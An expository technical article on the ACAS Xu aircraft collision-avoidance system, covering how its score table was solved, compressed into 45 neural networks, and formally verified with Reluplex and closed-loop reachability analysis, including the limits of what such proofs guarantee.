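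The last version still had a risk ratio of 1.48%. The system caused more than half of the remaining NMACs by intervening in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. The team gives such cases particular attention, but no setting of the weights is likely to remove them all, because an order issued under uncertainty is sometimes wrong.

### From the solution to the stored table

The vertical table of 2012 took up about 300 megabytes. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu originally needed hundreds of gigabytes, because each new variable multiplies the number of grid points by the number of values it can take. The thinned copy is 180 times smaller and has 120 million points, so the full grid must have had about 22 billion. With five scores per point and four bytes per score, that comes to over 400 gigabytes.

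The table was thinned after the optimisation. Points were removed mainly where the scores changed smoothly between neighbouring points, to limit how much the advice got worse. The thinned table still has 600 million scores.

Earlier work on ACAS Xa had found that software could save space by storing the vertical table's many identical entries only once, and that storing each number with half the usual precision caused no appreciable loss of performance. Merging identical entries did not shrink the horizontal table enough, and a method that exploited the table's symmetry hurt performance before the table reached the required size.

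The real state of an encounter almost never falls exactly on a grid point, so the ACAS Xu prototype uses the scores of the nearest one. If the grid had points at distances of 1,000 and 1,400 feet, an intruder at 1,190 feet would get the scores for 1,000 feet and an intruder at 1,210 feet would get those for 1,400. The scores change abruptly at the boundary, and the advisory may change too. The thinned grid has larger cells than the full one, so a single set of scores covers states that the optimisation treated separately.

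The vertical logic interpolates instead. Its early version had a grid point every 100 feet of altitude difference, so at 130 feet it would weight the scores for 100 feet at 70% and those for 200 feet at 30%. Julian and colleagues believe their networks outperformed the table in simulation because a network is continuous and smooths out the artefacts of reading the table. If so, the thinned table and its lookup had already lost some of the quality of the original solution.

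### From table entries to one advisory

Sensors give only an approximate position and speed for the intruder. ACAS Xu handles this with an unscented Kalman filter, a tracking program that combines each new measurement with a prediction from the previous ones. It represents the remaining uncertainty by several possible states, called samples, each with a weight. The system looks up the scores for every sample and picks the advisory with the highest weighted average:

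best advisory = the a with the highest Σ b(s⁽ⁱ⁾) × Q(s⁽ⁱ⁾, a)

Here s⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th sample, b(s⁽ⁱ⁾) is its weight, and Q is the score from the table, with high values being good.

In an invented example that leaves out the weak turns, the tracker cannot determine whether an approaching intruder will pass slightly to the left or right, and gives each possibility a weight of 0.5.

| Advisory | Score if the intruder is on the left | Score if the intruder is on the right | Weighted average |
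|---|---|---|---|
| COC | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Strong left turn | −0.70 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Strong right turn | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.40 |

The system gives no order, although a strong turn is better than COC for each sample. This may be reasonable, since the turn would be towards the intruder half the time. But neither table entry recommends this advisory, which affects what a property proved for single inputs means in flight, as the next section explains.

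Averaging is also a shortcut. A full solution would treat the uncertainty itself as part of the state, which makes the problem very hard to solve. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain in their 2010 report that averaging amounts to assuming all uncertainty will vanish at the next step. It therefore undervalues actions that gather information. They thought this hardly mattered for the transponder and satellite-based sensors they considered, because an order to the pilot barely changes what the system can measure. ACAS Xu also relies on onboard radar, and a turn could take an intruder out of the radar's view, so their argument is less certain for ACAS Xu.

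After the lookup, further code may add online costs to the scores, and a large enough online cost can override any score in the table. These costs cover conditions that the state variables cannot express. For example, the only earlier order included in the state is the previous advisory, so the table cannot contain a rule that depends on how many reversals there have already been, such as the ban on a second reversal in ACAS Xa. Designers must either add a variable, which multiplies the size of the table, or apply the rule in flight. They face the same choice with an agreement between the aircraft's equipment and an intruder's about which way each aircraft will turn.

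A second intruder raises a further problem, because the MDP has only one. Adding another would mean five more state variables, namely its distance, direction, heading, speed and τ. ACAS Xu instead computes scores for each intruder separately and combines them, a method called utility fusion. Julian and colleagues mention two ways to do it. One adds up the scores, and the other considers only the worst-case intruder. The two can disagree, as in this invented example:

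| Advisory | Score for intruder A | Score for intruder B | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COC | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.55 | −0.50 |
| Strong left turn | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Strong right turn | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.30 |

The sum favours a left turn, while the worst case favours a right turn, which is not the best choice for either intruder alone. Neither method solves the two-intruder problem, because each score assumes that the ownship will be free to deal with one intruder as if the other did not exist. An alternative is to choose between finished advisories, for instance by following the one for the closest intruder, but this discards information about how bad the other advisories are.

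### Checking the logic with a model checker

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou examined the vertical logic with probabilistic model checking. A model checker works through every state of a probabilistic model and computes the probability that a stated event will occur. Unlike simulation, it covers every sequence of events that the model allows, including rare ones.

They worked from the 2011 report because they had no access to the newer version of ACAS X. Their model has five variables (the altitude difference, the two vertical speeds, the last advisory and the pilot's response) and covers the last 40 seconds before the aircraft meet horizontally. An NMAC occurs if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when they meet. At the original grid spacing, the model has 4.8 million states. PRISM, a standard model checker, could not process even a simplified version within ten minutes,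 so they wrote their own program, which saves memory by keeping only the results for the preceding second.

From the worst starting state, the probability of an NMAC was about 7 in 10,000. If the pilot always responded immediately, it fell to about 2 in 100 million, so almost all the NMACs in the model come from slow or absent responses.

They then traced the most likely NMAC with a perfectly responsive pilot. The ownship starts 1,000 feet below the intruder and climbs fast enough to pass well above it. With 22 seconds left, the intruder also begins to climb. Seven seconds later the system orders a descent, just as the intruder's climb starts to slow. The two aircraft end up 100 feet apart. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found it encouraging that the most likely failure requires such an unlucky series of manoeuvres. But the series is unlikely only if the intruder moves at random. An intruder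 whose pilot is reacting to the ownship may make matching changes much more often. They planned to model an adversarial pilot in later work.

They also looked for states in which the system gives no advisory although the chance of an NMAC exceeds 10%. They found some in the final 12 seconds or so, when both aircraft are level and less than 100 feet apart vertically, and attributed them to the costs used in the optimisation. The probability of reaching such a state was at most 0.3% from any starting state, so the gap rarely matters in the model.

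Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also looked for split advisories, in which the system gives an order, withdraws it and then gives another. In one trace the system orders a climb for two seconds, switches to COC and a second later orders a descent. They suggest a possible explanation, which they have not tested. The cost function penalises a direct change from climb to descend, so the system may reach a lower total cost by ending the first alert, which earns a small reward, and then taking the penalty for a new one.

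### How the grid changes the answer

The results also depended on the spacing of the grid. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou computed new logic on finer grids with the original weights. They expected fewer NMACs but got significantly more. The new logic had a lower expected cost, as it should, but achieved this by alerting less.

A likely reason is that a coarse grid blurs the edge of the danger zone. With points every 100 feet, an altitude difference of 150 feet lies halfway between a point that counts as an NMAC and one that does not, so interpolation assigns it half the cost of an NMAC. This makes encounters look more dangerous than they are and leads to earlier alerts. A finer grid reduces the blurring, so the same weights produce less caution. A weight can therefore be interpreted only together with the grid on which the designers chose it.

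Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore suggested choosing the desired performance first and then searching for weights that produce it. Their program searches for logic on the Pareto front, the set of solutions that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. In every case they tried, it either found logic that met the targets or showed that none existed. On finer grids, it found logic with about 17% fewer NMACs than the original and roughly equal performance on other measures. Most of the gain came from a finer grid for altitude difference, while refining only the grid for vertical speeds brought almost no improvement.

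They then compared the original logic with logic computed using new weights on a grid twice as fine in each variable. They checked the two logics on that grid, then on a much finer one with points every 10 feet of altitude difference.

| Logic | Grid used for checking | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Twice as fine | 4.85 | 0.631 |
| New | Twice as fine | 4.19 | 0.631 |
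| Original | Much finer | 2.90 | 0.625 |
| New | Much finer | 2.31 | 0.631 |

The new logic has fewer NMACs than the original on both grids. It also has slightly fewer alerts on the first grid, but more on the second. The estimated risk of the original logic falls by 40% merely because the grid used for checking is finer. A simulation of 38.8 million encounters, which used no grid, gave between 2.48 and 2.58 NMACs per 10,000 with the original logic. The first check had therefore overstated the risk almost twofold. This error was on the safe side, but the paper notes that the pattern does not guarantee this in general.

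The encounters started from positions chosen to make a collision likely, so the figures do not estimate risk in ordinary traffic. The simulation used the same motion model as the optimisation, so it could reveal errors due to the grid but not errors in that model.

Genin, Schmidt and colleagues later computed the probability of an event, and the most likely sequences leading to it, for all states of another model of ACAS X (*Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, 2016). Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead derived the geometric conditions under which an advisory is safe (*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, 2016). A later section discusses these conditions.

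Published work has not examined the ACAS Xu table as closely as the early vertical logic, but the table's size alone does not rule out such an analysis. The largest grid for which von Essen and Giannakopoulou give a count has 536 million states, over four times as many as the thinned horizontal table.

### What a proof about the table would guarantee

Someone with the full table could check that it solves the MDP by recomputing the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for each entry. If no entry differed from its recomputed value by more than a small amount ε, then after t backward steps the stored costs would be within t × ε of the true ones. With 40 steps and an ε of 0.0001, the largest possible error is 0.004. Julian and colleagues report that the best and second-best scores are close together in many states, so even an error this small could change some advisories. The bound would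 hold only for the full table, because the thinned copy, read by nearest neighbour, gives different scores at the points that were removed.

A property of the thinned table is easier to prove than the same property of a network. Every possible input receives the scores of one of 120 million points, so a program can check them all without special mathematics. For example, it could confirm that COC never has the best score when the intruder is within a certain distance and τ is zero. That would guarantee the result of one lookup for one intruder, but not the advisory produced after averaging, online costs and fusion.

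A model checker can prove a bound on the probability of an NMAC when the aircraft follows the table, which is closer to a guarantee of safety. To cover the system in flight, the model would have to include the thinned grid, the tracker's samples and the online costs. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou assumed that the system knows the exact positions and speeds. Any bound also depends on the motion model, whose random accelerations can't be justified by proof and need evidence from recorded flights.

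A proof also cannot settle whether the weights are right. The 2011 report contrasts the MDP approach with worst-case methods, which alert whenever some possible manoeuvre could lead to an NMAC. These methods alert so often that pilots may stop complying, and needless manoeuvres can create conflicts with other aircraft. An MDP instead weights each possibility by its probability and allows some unlikely NMACs in return for fewer alerts. But a property of the form "for every input in this range, the system alerts" is a worst-case requirement. A correctly solved table can violate it, as the missing alerts in the last few seconds show. If a verification program finds an input for which an ACAS Xu network violates such a property, the engineer should look up the same state in the table. If the table gives the same advisory, the network has reproduced the table correctly there, and any fault lies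 in the costs, the motion model or the property itself.

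## What a proof about one network establishes

A program can check the thinned score table entry by entry, but it can't check a neural network this way, because the network computes scores for any distance, angle and speed in its range, including values between the grid points. No list of tests can cover all these inputs, but Reluplex and later programs like it can prove statements about whole ranges of inputs at once. How much such a statement matters to an aircraft depends on which network it concerns, who chose the statement, and what the surrounding code does with the scores.

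### From one table to 45 networks

Julian and colleagues first trained a single large network on the whole thinned table. It takes the seven state variables and returns five scores. It has six hidden layers of units between input and output. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by learned weights, adds them up, and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network has about 600,000 learned numbers, or parameters.

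Training usually minimises the average squared difference between a network's outputs and the correct ones. This worked badly here because the two best scores are often so close that a small error swaps their order. Julian and colleagues therefore raised the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high, the errors that could cause a swap. The network then kept 90–94% of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72–74% under the ordinary method.

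Over all grid points, the network's scores had a root mean square error of 0.923, while the table's scores have a standard deviation of about 17.9. The network's best advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points, about 2.4 million states. This is lower than the rate for turns alone, presumably because COC is best at most points and easier to reproduce. The rate weights every grid point equally, so it does not measure how often the advisories would differ in flight.

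The large network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. With up to 30 intruders and several possible states for each, the equipment may have to compute hundreds of sets of scores every second. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the table by previous advisory (five values) and τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds), and trained a small network for each of the 45 combinations. Each small network takes the other five variables as input. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reports that hardware limits prompted the split, but that it also made proofs about each network easier.

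### The simulated networks and the verified ones

The figures of 0.923 and 2.02% are for the single large network. Julian and colleagues give plots of the advisories and simulation results for the 45 small networks, but no comparable error rates.

The small networks in their simulations also seem to differ in size from those in the proofs. Julian and colleagues describe six hidden layers of 45 units and approximately 11,000 parameters per network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes six hidden layers with 300 units in total, or 50 per layer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a report on an annual contest for verification programs that uses the same networks as *Reluplex*, gives the same size. With five inputs and five outputs, layers of 45 units give 10,850 parameters and layers of 50 give 13,305. The figure of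 11,000 therefore fits layers of 45 units, so the 45 is unlikely to be a simple misprint.

The history also suggests that the simulated and verified sets of networks differ. Katz and colleagues worked with an "early prototype". Julian and colleagues describe two later changes to the training data, and trained a new set of 45 networks after each. No source states that the simulated and verified sets differ, but nobody has shown that they are the same. Until someone does, the good simulation results for one set cannot be combined with the proofs about the other as if both concerned one system.

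### How Reluplex proves a property

A property of an ACAS Xu network has the form

for every input x in X, the output N(x) lies in Y

where X gives a range for each of the five inputs and Y consists of linear conditions on the scores, such as "the score for COC is higher than the score for strong left". It is an open-loop property, meaning that it concerns one run of the network. The verified networks give the best advisory the lowest score.

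Reluplex searches for a counterexample, here an input in X whose output lies outside Y, and the property holds if there is none.

The ReLUs make this search hard because each has two possible states, passing its input on or outputting zero. Once every ReLU's state is known, the network reduces to linear equations, which the standard simplex method handles well. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by treating the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables. These values may temporarily break the ReLU rule, and Reluplex corrects the violations one by one. It splits the problem into two cases, one for each state, only after it has corrected the same ReLU five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, which often determines the states of more ReLUs without a split.

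An invented network with one input x computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the claim to prove is that y is at most 1 for every x from −1 to 1. A counterexample would need y > 1. Each ReLU outputs at most 1, but adding these bounds shows only that y is at most 2, so the program has to split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second term is zero and y = x. If x is at most 0, the first term is zero and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so there is no counterexample.

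Katz and colleagues tested ten properties in this way:

| Property | Claim | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the COC score is at most 1,500 | 45 | True for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder: COC is not the worst advisory | 36 | True for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: COC is not the best | 42 | True |
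| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: COC is not the best | 42 | True |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right is the best | 1 | True |
| 6 | Distant intruder: COC is the best | 1 | True |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: a strong turn is never the best | 1 | No answer |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: COC or weak left is the best | 1 | False |
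| 9 | Nearby intruder after a weak right: strong left is the best | 1 | True |
| 10 | Distant intruder after a strong left: COC is the best | 1 | True |

Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the rest. Some searches were still long, and property 6 took about 50 hours on its one network. The competition now allows 116 seconds per problem. It runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. Katz and colleagues had left out 15 of these on purpose, nine for property 2 and three each for properties 3 and 4. If a network violates the property in one of those 15 cases, that doesn't contradict any claim made about it.

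### Property 3 in feet and knots

Property 3 sounds close to what a passenger would want: if the intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the ownship, the network never scores COC best. These are its ranges:

| Input | Range | In everyday units |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | About 0.25 to 0.3 nautical miles |
| Direction of the intruder θ | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | Within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead |
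| Relative heading ψ | 3.10 to 3.1416 radians | 177.6 to 180 degrees, almost exactly opposite |
| Ownship's speed | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 581 to 711 knots |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 569 to 711 knots |

The property itself sets only lower limits for the speeds, and 1,200 feet per second is the top of the networks' range.

At these speeds the gap closes by at least 1,940 feet per second, so the aircraft meet in less than a second. If the ownship started a strong turn immediately, it would move about 22 feet sideways in that time. Moving 500 feet sideways takes more than four seconds of turning, so even with a pilot who responded instantly, the network would have to advise the turn when the aircraft were at least 8,500 feet apart. The proof shows that 42 networks still advise a turn when it is too late for a turn to help. This rules out a serious defect in those networks, but it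 does not show that they alert in time.

The range for ψ also leaves a gap. Angles run from −π to π, and both ends represent the exactly opposite heading. The range covers an intruder whose heading is 2 degrees to one side of that (ψ ≈ 3.11) but not its mirror image (ψ ≈ −3.11). Nothing in a network's structure forces it to treat the two alike.

Katz and colleagues leave out the three networks for a previous advisory of COC and a τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds, presumably because COC is right when vertical separation will last that long. They include the one for a τ of 40 seconds, although the aircraft would pass each other some 39 seconds before losing vertical separation. The proof shows that this network never gives COC the best score in the box, but not whether that is useful caution or a needless alert.

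### Where the properties come from

According to Katz and colleagues, the properties are meant to ensure that the networks do not advise unnecessary turns, that the regions in which they alert are uniform, and that strong turns do not appear when τ is high. Their paper shows a map of a head-on encounter, coloured by the best advisory for each position of the intruder. Such a map comes from a finite sample of inputs. Several of the properties in effect formalise what the map seems to show, and proving them rules out exceptions between the sampled points. This is a good way to find errors introduced during compression, but it does not derive from the motion of aircraft which advisories are needed to prevent an NMAC.

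The properties' descriptions in words are often much broader than their formulas. In words, Property 6 is that the network advises COC if the intruder is sufficiently far away. Its formula covers only intruders more than 40 degrees off the nose whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of opposite, and it applies only to the network for a τ of zero and no earlier alert. Property 5, about a near intruder on the left, covers distances of 250 to 400 feet, also at a τ of zero. By the usual definition, two aircraft that close are already in an NMAC.

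Property 2 shows how hard it is to write a correct requirement. It requires that COC not have the worst of the five scores when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 9.2 nautical miles) and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the ownship flies at 1,145 or more. The odd precision suggests that the distance was a round number in the networks' internal rescaled units and was then converted to feet. Katz and colleagues tested the 36 networks for which the previous advisory is a turn, and 35 violated the property. They report that the violations later proved acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. They do not say who judged them acceptable, or against what standard.

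Their explanation also seems incomplete. A bias towards repeating a left turn explains why the left turn ranks above COC. For COC to come last, the network must also rank a strong right turn above it, which would be a reversal.

A penalty in the table that Julian and colleagues describe may explain this. When the previous advisory is a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight, the table penalizes COC so that alerts do not end too early. The penalty applies even when the aircraft are far apart. It lowers a score from about zero to −15 or lower, and higher scores are better. A slow intruder nine miles ahead of a very fast ownship can meet the 4,000-foot condition, and the ownship would reach it in less than a minute. If the verified networks were trained on scores that included the penalty, they reproduced the table correctly, and property 2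 misstated what the designers wanted. Katz and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

Property 8 had the opposite outcome. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advisory was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already pointed to such a discrepancy. Here the table was the reference and the network was wrong, so Katz and colleagues planned to retrain it. In both cases Reluplex worked correctly, and people had to decide afterwards whether to change the network or drop the requirement. Premise 4, that the proved property is the right one, depends on such decisions.

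Requirements can also change when later papers restate them. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) states property 2 as a requirement that COC never be the optimal action, so an output is unsafe when COC has the lowest score. The original property, from Katz and colleagues, instead forbids COC from having the highest score. For a distant and much slower intruder, COC is usually the sensible advice, so the altered version labels sensible behaviour unsafe. It still works for comparing the speed and precision of two programs, but as a statement about aircraft it is close to the reverse of what Katz and colleagues meant.

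Local robustness can be defined without any knowledge of aviation. A network is locally robust at an input if the best advisory stays the same for every input within a distance δ of it. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test one network at five arbitrary inputs. For one of them, Reluplex found a different advisory within a distance of 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. But the advisory has to change somewhere between "turn left" and "turn right", so inputs near such a border will always fail the test. A network can also be robust around an input at which its advice is wrong.

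### From the network's scores to an advisory

The ACAS Xu prototype averages the scores over the tracker's weighted samples before it chooses an advisory. Even if someone has proved the right property for the right network, the property's form determines whether it still holds after the averaging.

"Strong right scores best" survives. If strong right has a score no higher than COC's for each sample, then multiplying by weights that are zero or positive and adding up keeps it that way:

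Σ b(s⁽ⁱ⁾) × Q(s⁽ⁱ⁾, strong right) ≤ Σ b(s⁽ⁱ⁾) × Q(s⁽ⁱ⁾, COC)

The same holds for the comparison with each of the other three advisories, so strong right also has the best average.

"COC is never best" does not survive. It says that some turn beats COC for every input, but it may be a different turn each time. Here is an invented example with two samples of equal weight, in which the lowest score is best:

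| | COC | Weak left | Strong right | Other two turns | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Weak left |
| Sample 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Strong right |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | COC |

Both samples satisfy the property, but the system advises "clear of conflict" (COC). Properties 3 and 4, which rule out COC for an intruder straight ahead, have this form. The best turn is also most likely to change from left to right between samples when the intruder is straight ahead.

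A verifier could instead prove a condition stronger than property 3, for instance that COC's score is always higher than the average of the scores for strong left and strong right. This is a single linear condition, so it still holds when scores are averaged, and Reluplex accepts conditions of this kind. If it holds, at least one strong turn also has a lower averaged score than COC. The networks might not satisfy this stronger condition, though.

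Even "strong right scores best" carries over from the samples to their weighted average only if no weight is negative. Some versions of the unscented Kalman filter give the central sample a negative weight, and Julian and colleagues do not say which version they use. For example, the weights could be −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, with strong right scoring 0 on all three samples and COC scoring 9, 1 and 1. Strong right has the lower, and so better, score on each sample, but COC's weighted average is about −1.7 and strong right's is 0, so COC is chosen.

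All the samples must also lie inside the proved range X. The box in property 3 is 300 feet deep and roughly 200 feet wide, and a tracker with ordinary sensor errors will often place some samples outside it. The proof also cannot cover a second intruder. When the system adds up the scores for two intruders, the second intruder's scores may outweigh any preference the proof established for the first.

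Online costs matter in a similar way. One of them penalizes COC and weak turns if the previous advisory was a strong turn. Property 10 concerns the network used after a strong left. The proof shows that this network scores COC best for certain distant intruders, but the online cost is then added to COC's score, so the system may keep ordering a turn. If the cost is a fixed number c, a verifier can account for it by proving that COC's score plus c is still the lowest. If a proof shows that COC is never best, adding a cost only to COC does not invalidate it.

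Julian and colleagues later also moved the 4,000-foot penalty on COC out of the networks, because its abrupt edges were hard for a network to learn. The surrounding code now computes how close the aircraft would pass and adds the penalty afterwards. That computation involves division and a square root, which Reluplex's linear conditions cannot express. For a penalty of known size, proving the property both with and without the penalty would avoid this problem. A proof about the networks alone establishes little about what the system does near the edge of the penalty zone.

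Finally, the system switches between networks during a flight. Each advisory becomes the previous advisory one second later and so determines which network is used next. Property 5 covers only the network for a previous advisory of COC. Once that network advises a strong right turn, the next decision comes from the network for a previous strong right, which property 5 does not cover. The network also changes as τ counts down. The table picks the nearest grid point, and a set of networks needs a similar rule. If that rule also picks the nearest value, a τ of 3.1 seconds selects the network for 5 seconds and a τ of 2.9 selects the one for 1 second. Julian and colleagues trained these networks separately, so their outputs need not agree at the boundary. To cover one real situation, a verifier has to prove the property for every network that the system could reach in it. Even then, the proofs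 cover single decisions, not the path that results from them.

### Real numbers and floating-point code

The proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Avionics software would typically compute it with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after every operation. Because of the rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum.

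*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as its input grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, its output falls from 0.9375 at an input of 15 to 0.93749994 at an input of about 15.000003. A proof in exact arithmetic that SoftSign never decreases would therefore not hold for the 32-bit code.

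Rounding errors can make the verifier's result wrong. Reluplex computes in 64-bit floating point because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 pivot steps, it measures the accumulated error, and if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶, it restores its equations from the original ones. Katz and colleagues state that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness, so Reluplex could still report that a property holds when it does not.

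The usual way to guard against errors in a verifier is to have it write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check each step. Marabou, a later verifier, can do this. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), whose tests include four properties for each ACAS Xu network, reports methods that make such proofs 37–82% smaller and cut the checking time by up to 88%. Once a proof has been checked, an error in the verifier no longer matters, but the theorem is still about exact arithmetic on real numbers, not the rounded arithmetic a computer uses.

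Rounding in the deployed network is harder to deal with. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network and unsound for the same network as it runs on a given machine. They tested well-known verifiers on networks designed to expose this difference, and none was sound for every deployment. A common method of computing bounds remains sound if it uses exactly the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed code. The guarantee fails if the order is unknown or varies between runs, as it often does on graphics processors.

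Another approach is to verify the program code itself, since general software verifiers already reason about floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small verification problems in C, ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and an ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers.

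*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses floating-point execution for robustness properties, but no published proof appears to cover the ACAS Xu networks as floating-point code.

According to MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, two versions of the networks are in circulation. One accepts feet, radians and feet per second directly, while the competition's version requires shifted and rescaled inputs and outputs. A proof about the competition's version applies to an aircraft only if the onboard code rescales the inputs in the same way, and this rescaling also involves rounding.

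ACAS Xu is still one of the easier cases for closing this gap. The networks are tiny by current standards, and avionics engineers can fix the processor, the precision and the order of operations in advance. A verifier could then prove each property with a margin. If it shows that COC's score exceeds a certain turn's score by at least m throughout X, and a separate analysis shows that rounding changes every score by less than m/2, the property also holds for the code. This will work best well inside a region where one advisory scores clearly better than the others. Near the borders between advisories, the best two scores are almost equal, so the margin approaches zero and rounding alone can change the advisory.

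## Whether safe single decisions add up to safe flight

A network makes about sixty decisions in a one-minute encounter, and a proof about single runs may cover only one of them. Property 4, for example, rules out COC when the ownship is directly behind a slower intruder, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and on exactly the same heading. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, describe this property as a check for an imminent collision.

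Suppose the ownship flies at 1,000 feet per second and the intruder, 1,800 feet ahead on the same heading, flies at 800, so they will meet in 9 seconds. A hypothetical controller orders a strong left turn, a strong right turn and then COC, one second apart. The first order satisfies property 4. The property does not apply to the second decision, because the headings now differ by 3 degrees, or to the third, because the distance has fallen to 1,400 feet. The ownship is then back on its original heading, 52 feet to the left of its original path, and passes the intruder well inside the 500-foot limit, so the encounter ends in an NMAC even though the controller never violated the property.

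Whether two aircraft stay apart is a closed-loop property, meaning it depends on the whole series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves after each one.

### What a closed-loop proof needs

A closed-loop proof needs a plant model, a set of initial states, an unsafe set and a time step. Bak and Tran (2022) made simple choices for all four in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

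Their plant model treats each aircraft as a point that moves in a plane at constant speed:

x′ = v cos h

y′ = v sin h

h′ = u

Here x and y give the position, v is the speed, h is the heading and u is the turn rate. For the ownship, u is either 0 or a turn of 1.5 or 3 degrees per second to the left or right, depending on the advisory. For the intruder, u is always 0, so it flies straight. The system has exact values for both aircraft's positions and speeds, and the ownship follows each advisory with no pilot delay.

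In the initial states the intruder is more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) away, which is beyond the networks' range, so the system always gives COC. A state is unsafe if the horizontal distance is below 500 feet and τ is zero. Either the aircraft fly at the same altitude throughout, so that τ is always zero, or τ counts down by one each second.

The network decides once a second, and Bak and Tran check for an NMAC only at those moments. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the unsafe circle, which is 1,000 feet wide, in less than half a second, so an NMAC could begin and end between two checks.

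Most of these choices make the system's task easier by leaving out noisy sensors, slow pilots or a turning intruder. A collision under these conditions is therefore strong evidence against the networks, but a proof of safety is only weak evidence that they are safe in real flight.

### Searching forwards and backwards

Forward reachability starts from the initial states. A program works out every advisory the network could give in those states, computes the states each advisory could lead to one step later, and collects them into a new set. It repeats this until the set touches the unsafe set, the encounter ends, or a step adds no new states. In the last case, the proof also holds for all later times.

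The program usually cannot compute these sets exactly, so it computes larger sets that are certain to contain them. Suppose a network orders a strong left turn in the left half of a small region of states and a strong right turn in the right half. The program may record only that both orders occur in the region. It then also follows an aircraft that turns right from the left half, which never happens. If no path leads to an NMAC, the real system is safe under the plant model. But if such an impossible path leads to one, the proof fails even though the real system may be safe. Smaller regions reduce the error but take longer to compute.

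Backward reachability starts from the unsafe set, computes which states could have led there one second earlier, and repeats this step. If the search reaches an initial state, it has found a route to a collision, and if it runs out of earlier states first, no initial state can lead to one. The unsafe set is tiny compared with the space around it, so a backward search has far fewer starting points than a forward search.

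The plant model makes it easy to step backward in time. While the turn rate is fixed, the ownship's velocity only rotates, so one second of flight multiplies the positions and velocities by a fixed matrix, and the inverse matrix gives the exact state one second earlier. The hard part is finding which of the earlier states would have made the network give the advisory in question.

### Bak and Tran's search

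Bak and Tran dealt with this by rounding positions to steps of 500 feet, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. All states in the same grid cell give the network the same input, so one run of the network gives the advisory for the whole cell.

They then divided up the unsafe set. Only relative position matters, so they placed the intruder at the origin, flying east. The ownship can be in any of 4 squares, 11 speed intervals and 240 heading intervals, and the intruder in any of 12 speed intervals. There are 5 possible previous advisories and 2 cases for τ, which makes

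4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions

For each partition, the program does the following:

1. It takes the advisory that led into the partition and undoes one second of flight under it.
2. It lists the grid cells that overlap the resulting set of earlier states.
3. It runs the network on each cell, once for each of the five advisories that could have been in force before, and keeps the cells where the network gives the required advisory.
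4. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, it reports a route to a collision. Otherwise it repeats the procedure for each remaining cell, until none is left.

One collision found by searching backward ends with the aircraft 254 feet apart after a strong right turn. One second earlier, they were 1,299 feet apart and the previous advisory was a weak right turn. The network for that previous advisory does output a strong right turn in that state, so this step can occur, and the search continues back through 2,359 feet to the start.

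If the search finds no route from any partition, the rounded system is safe under the plant model. If it finds one, Bak and Tran simulate the encounter again from a starting point on that route, using the original networks without rounding. If the original networks avoid the collision, they halve the grid steps and search again.

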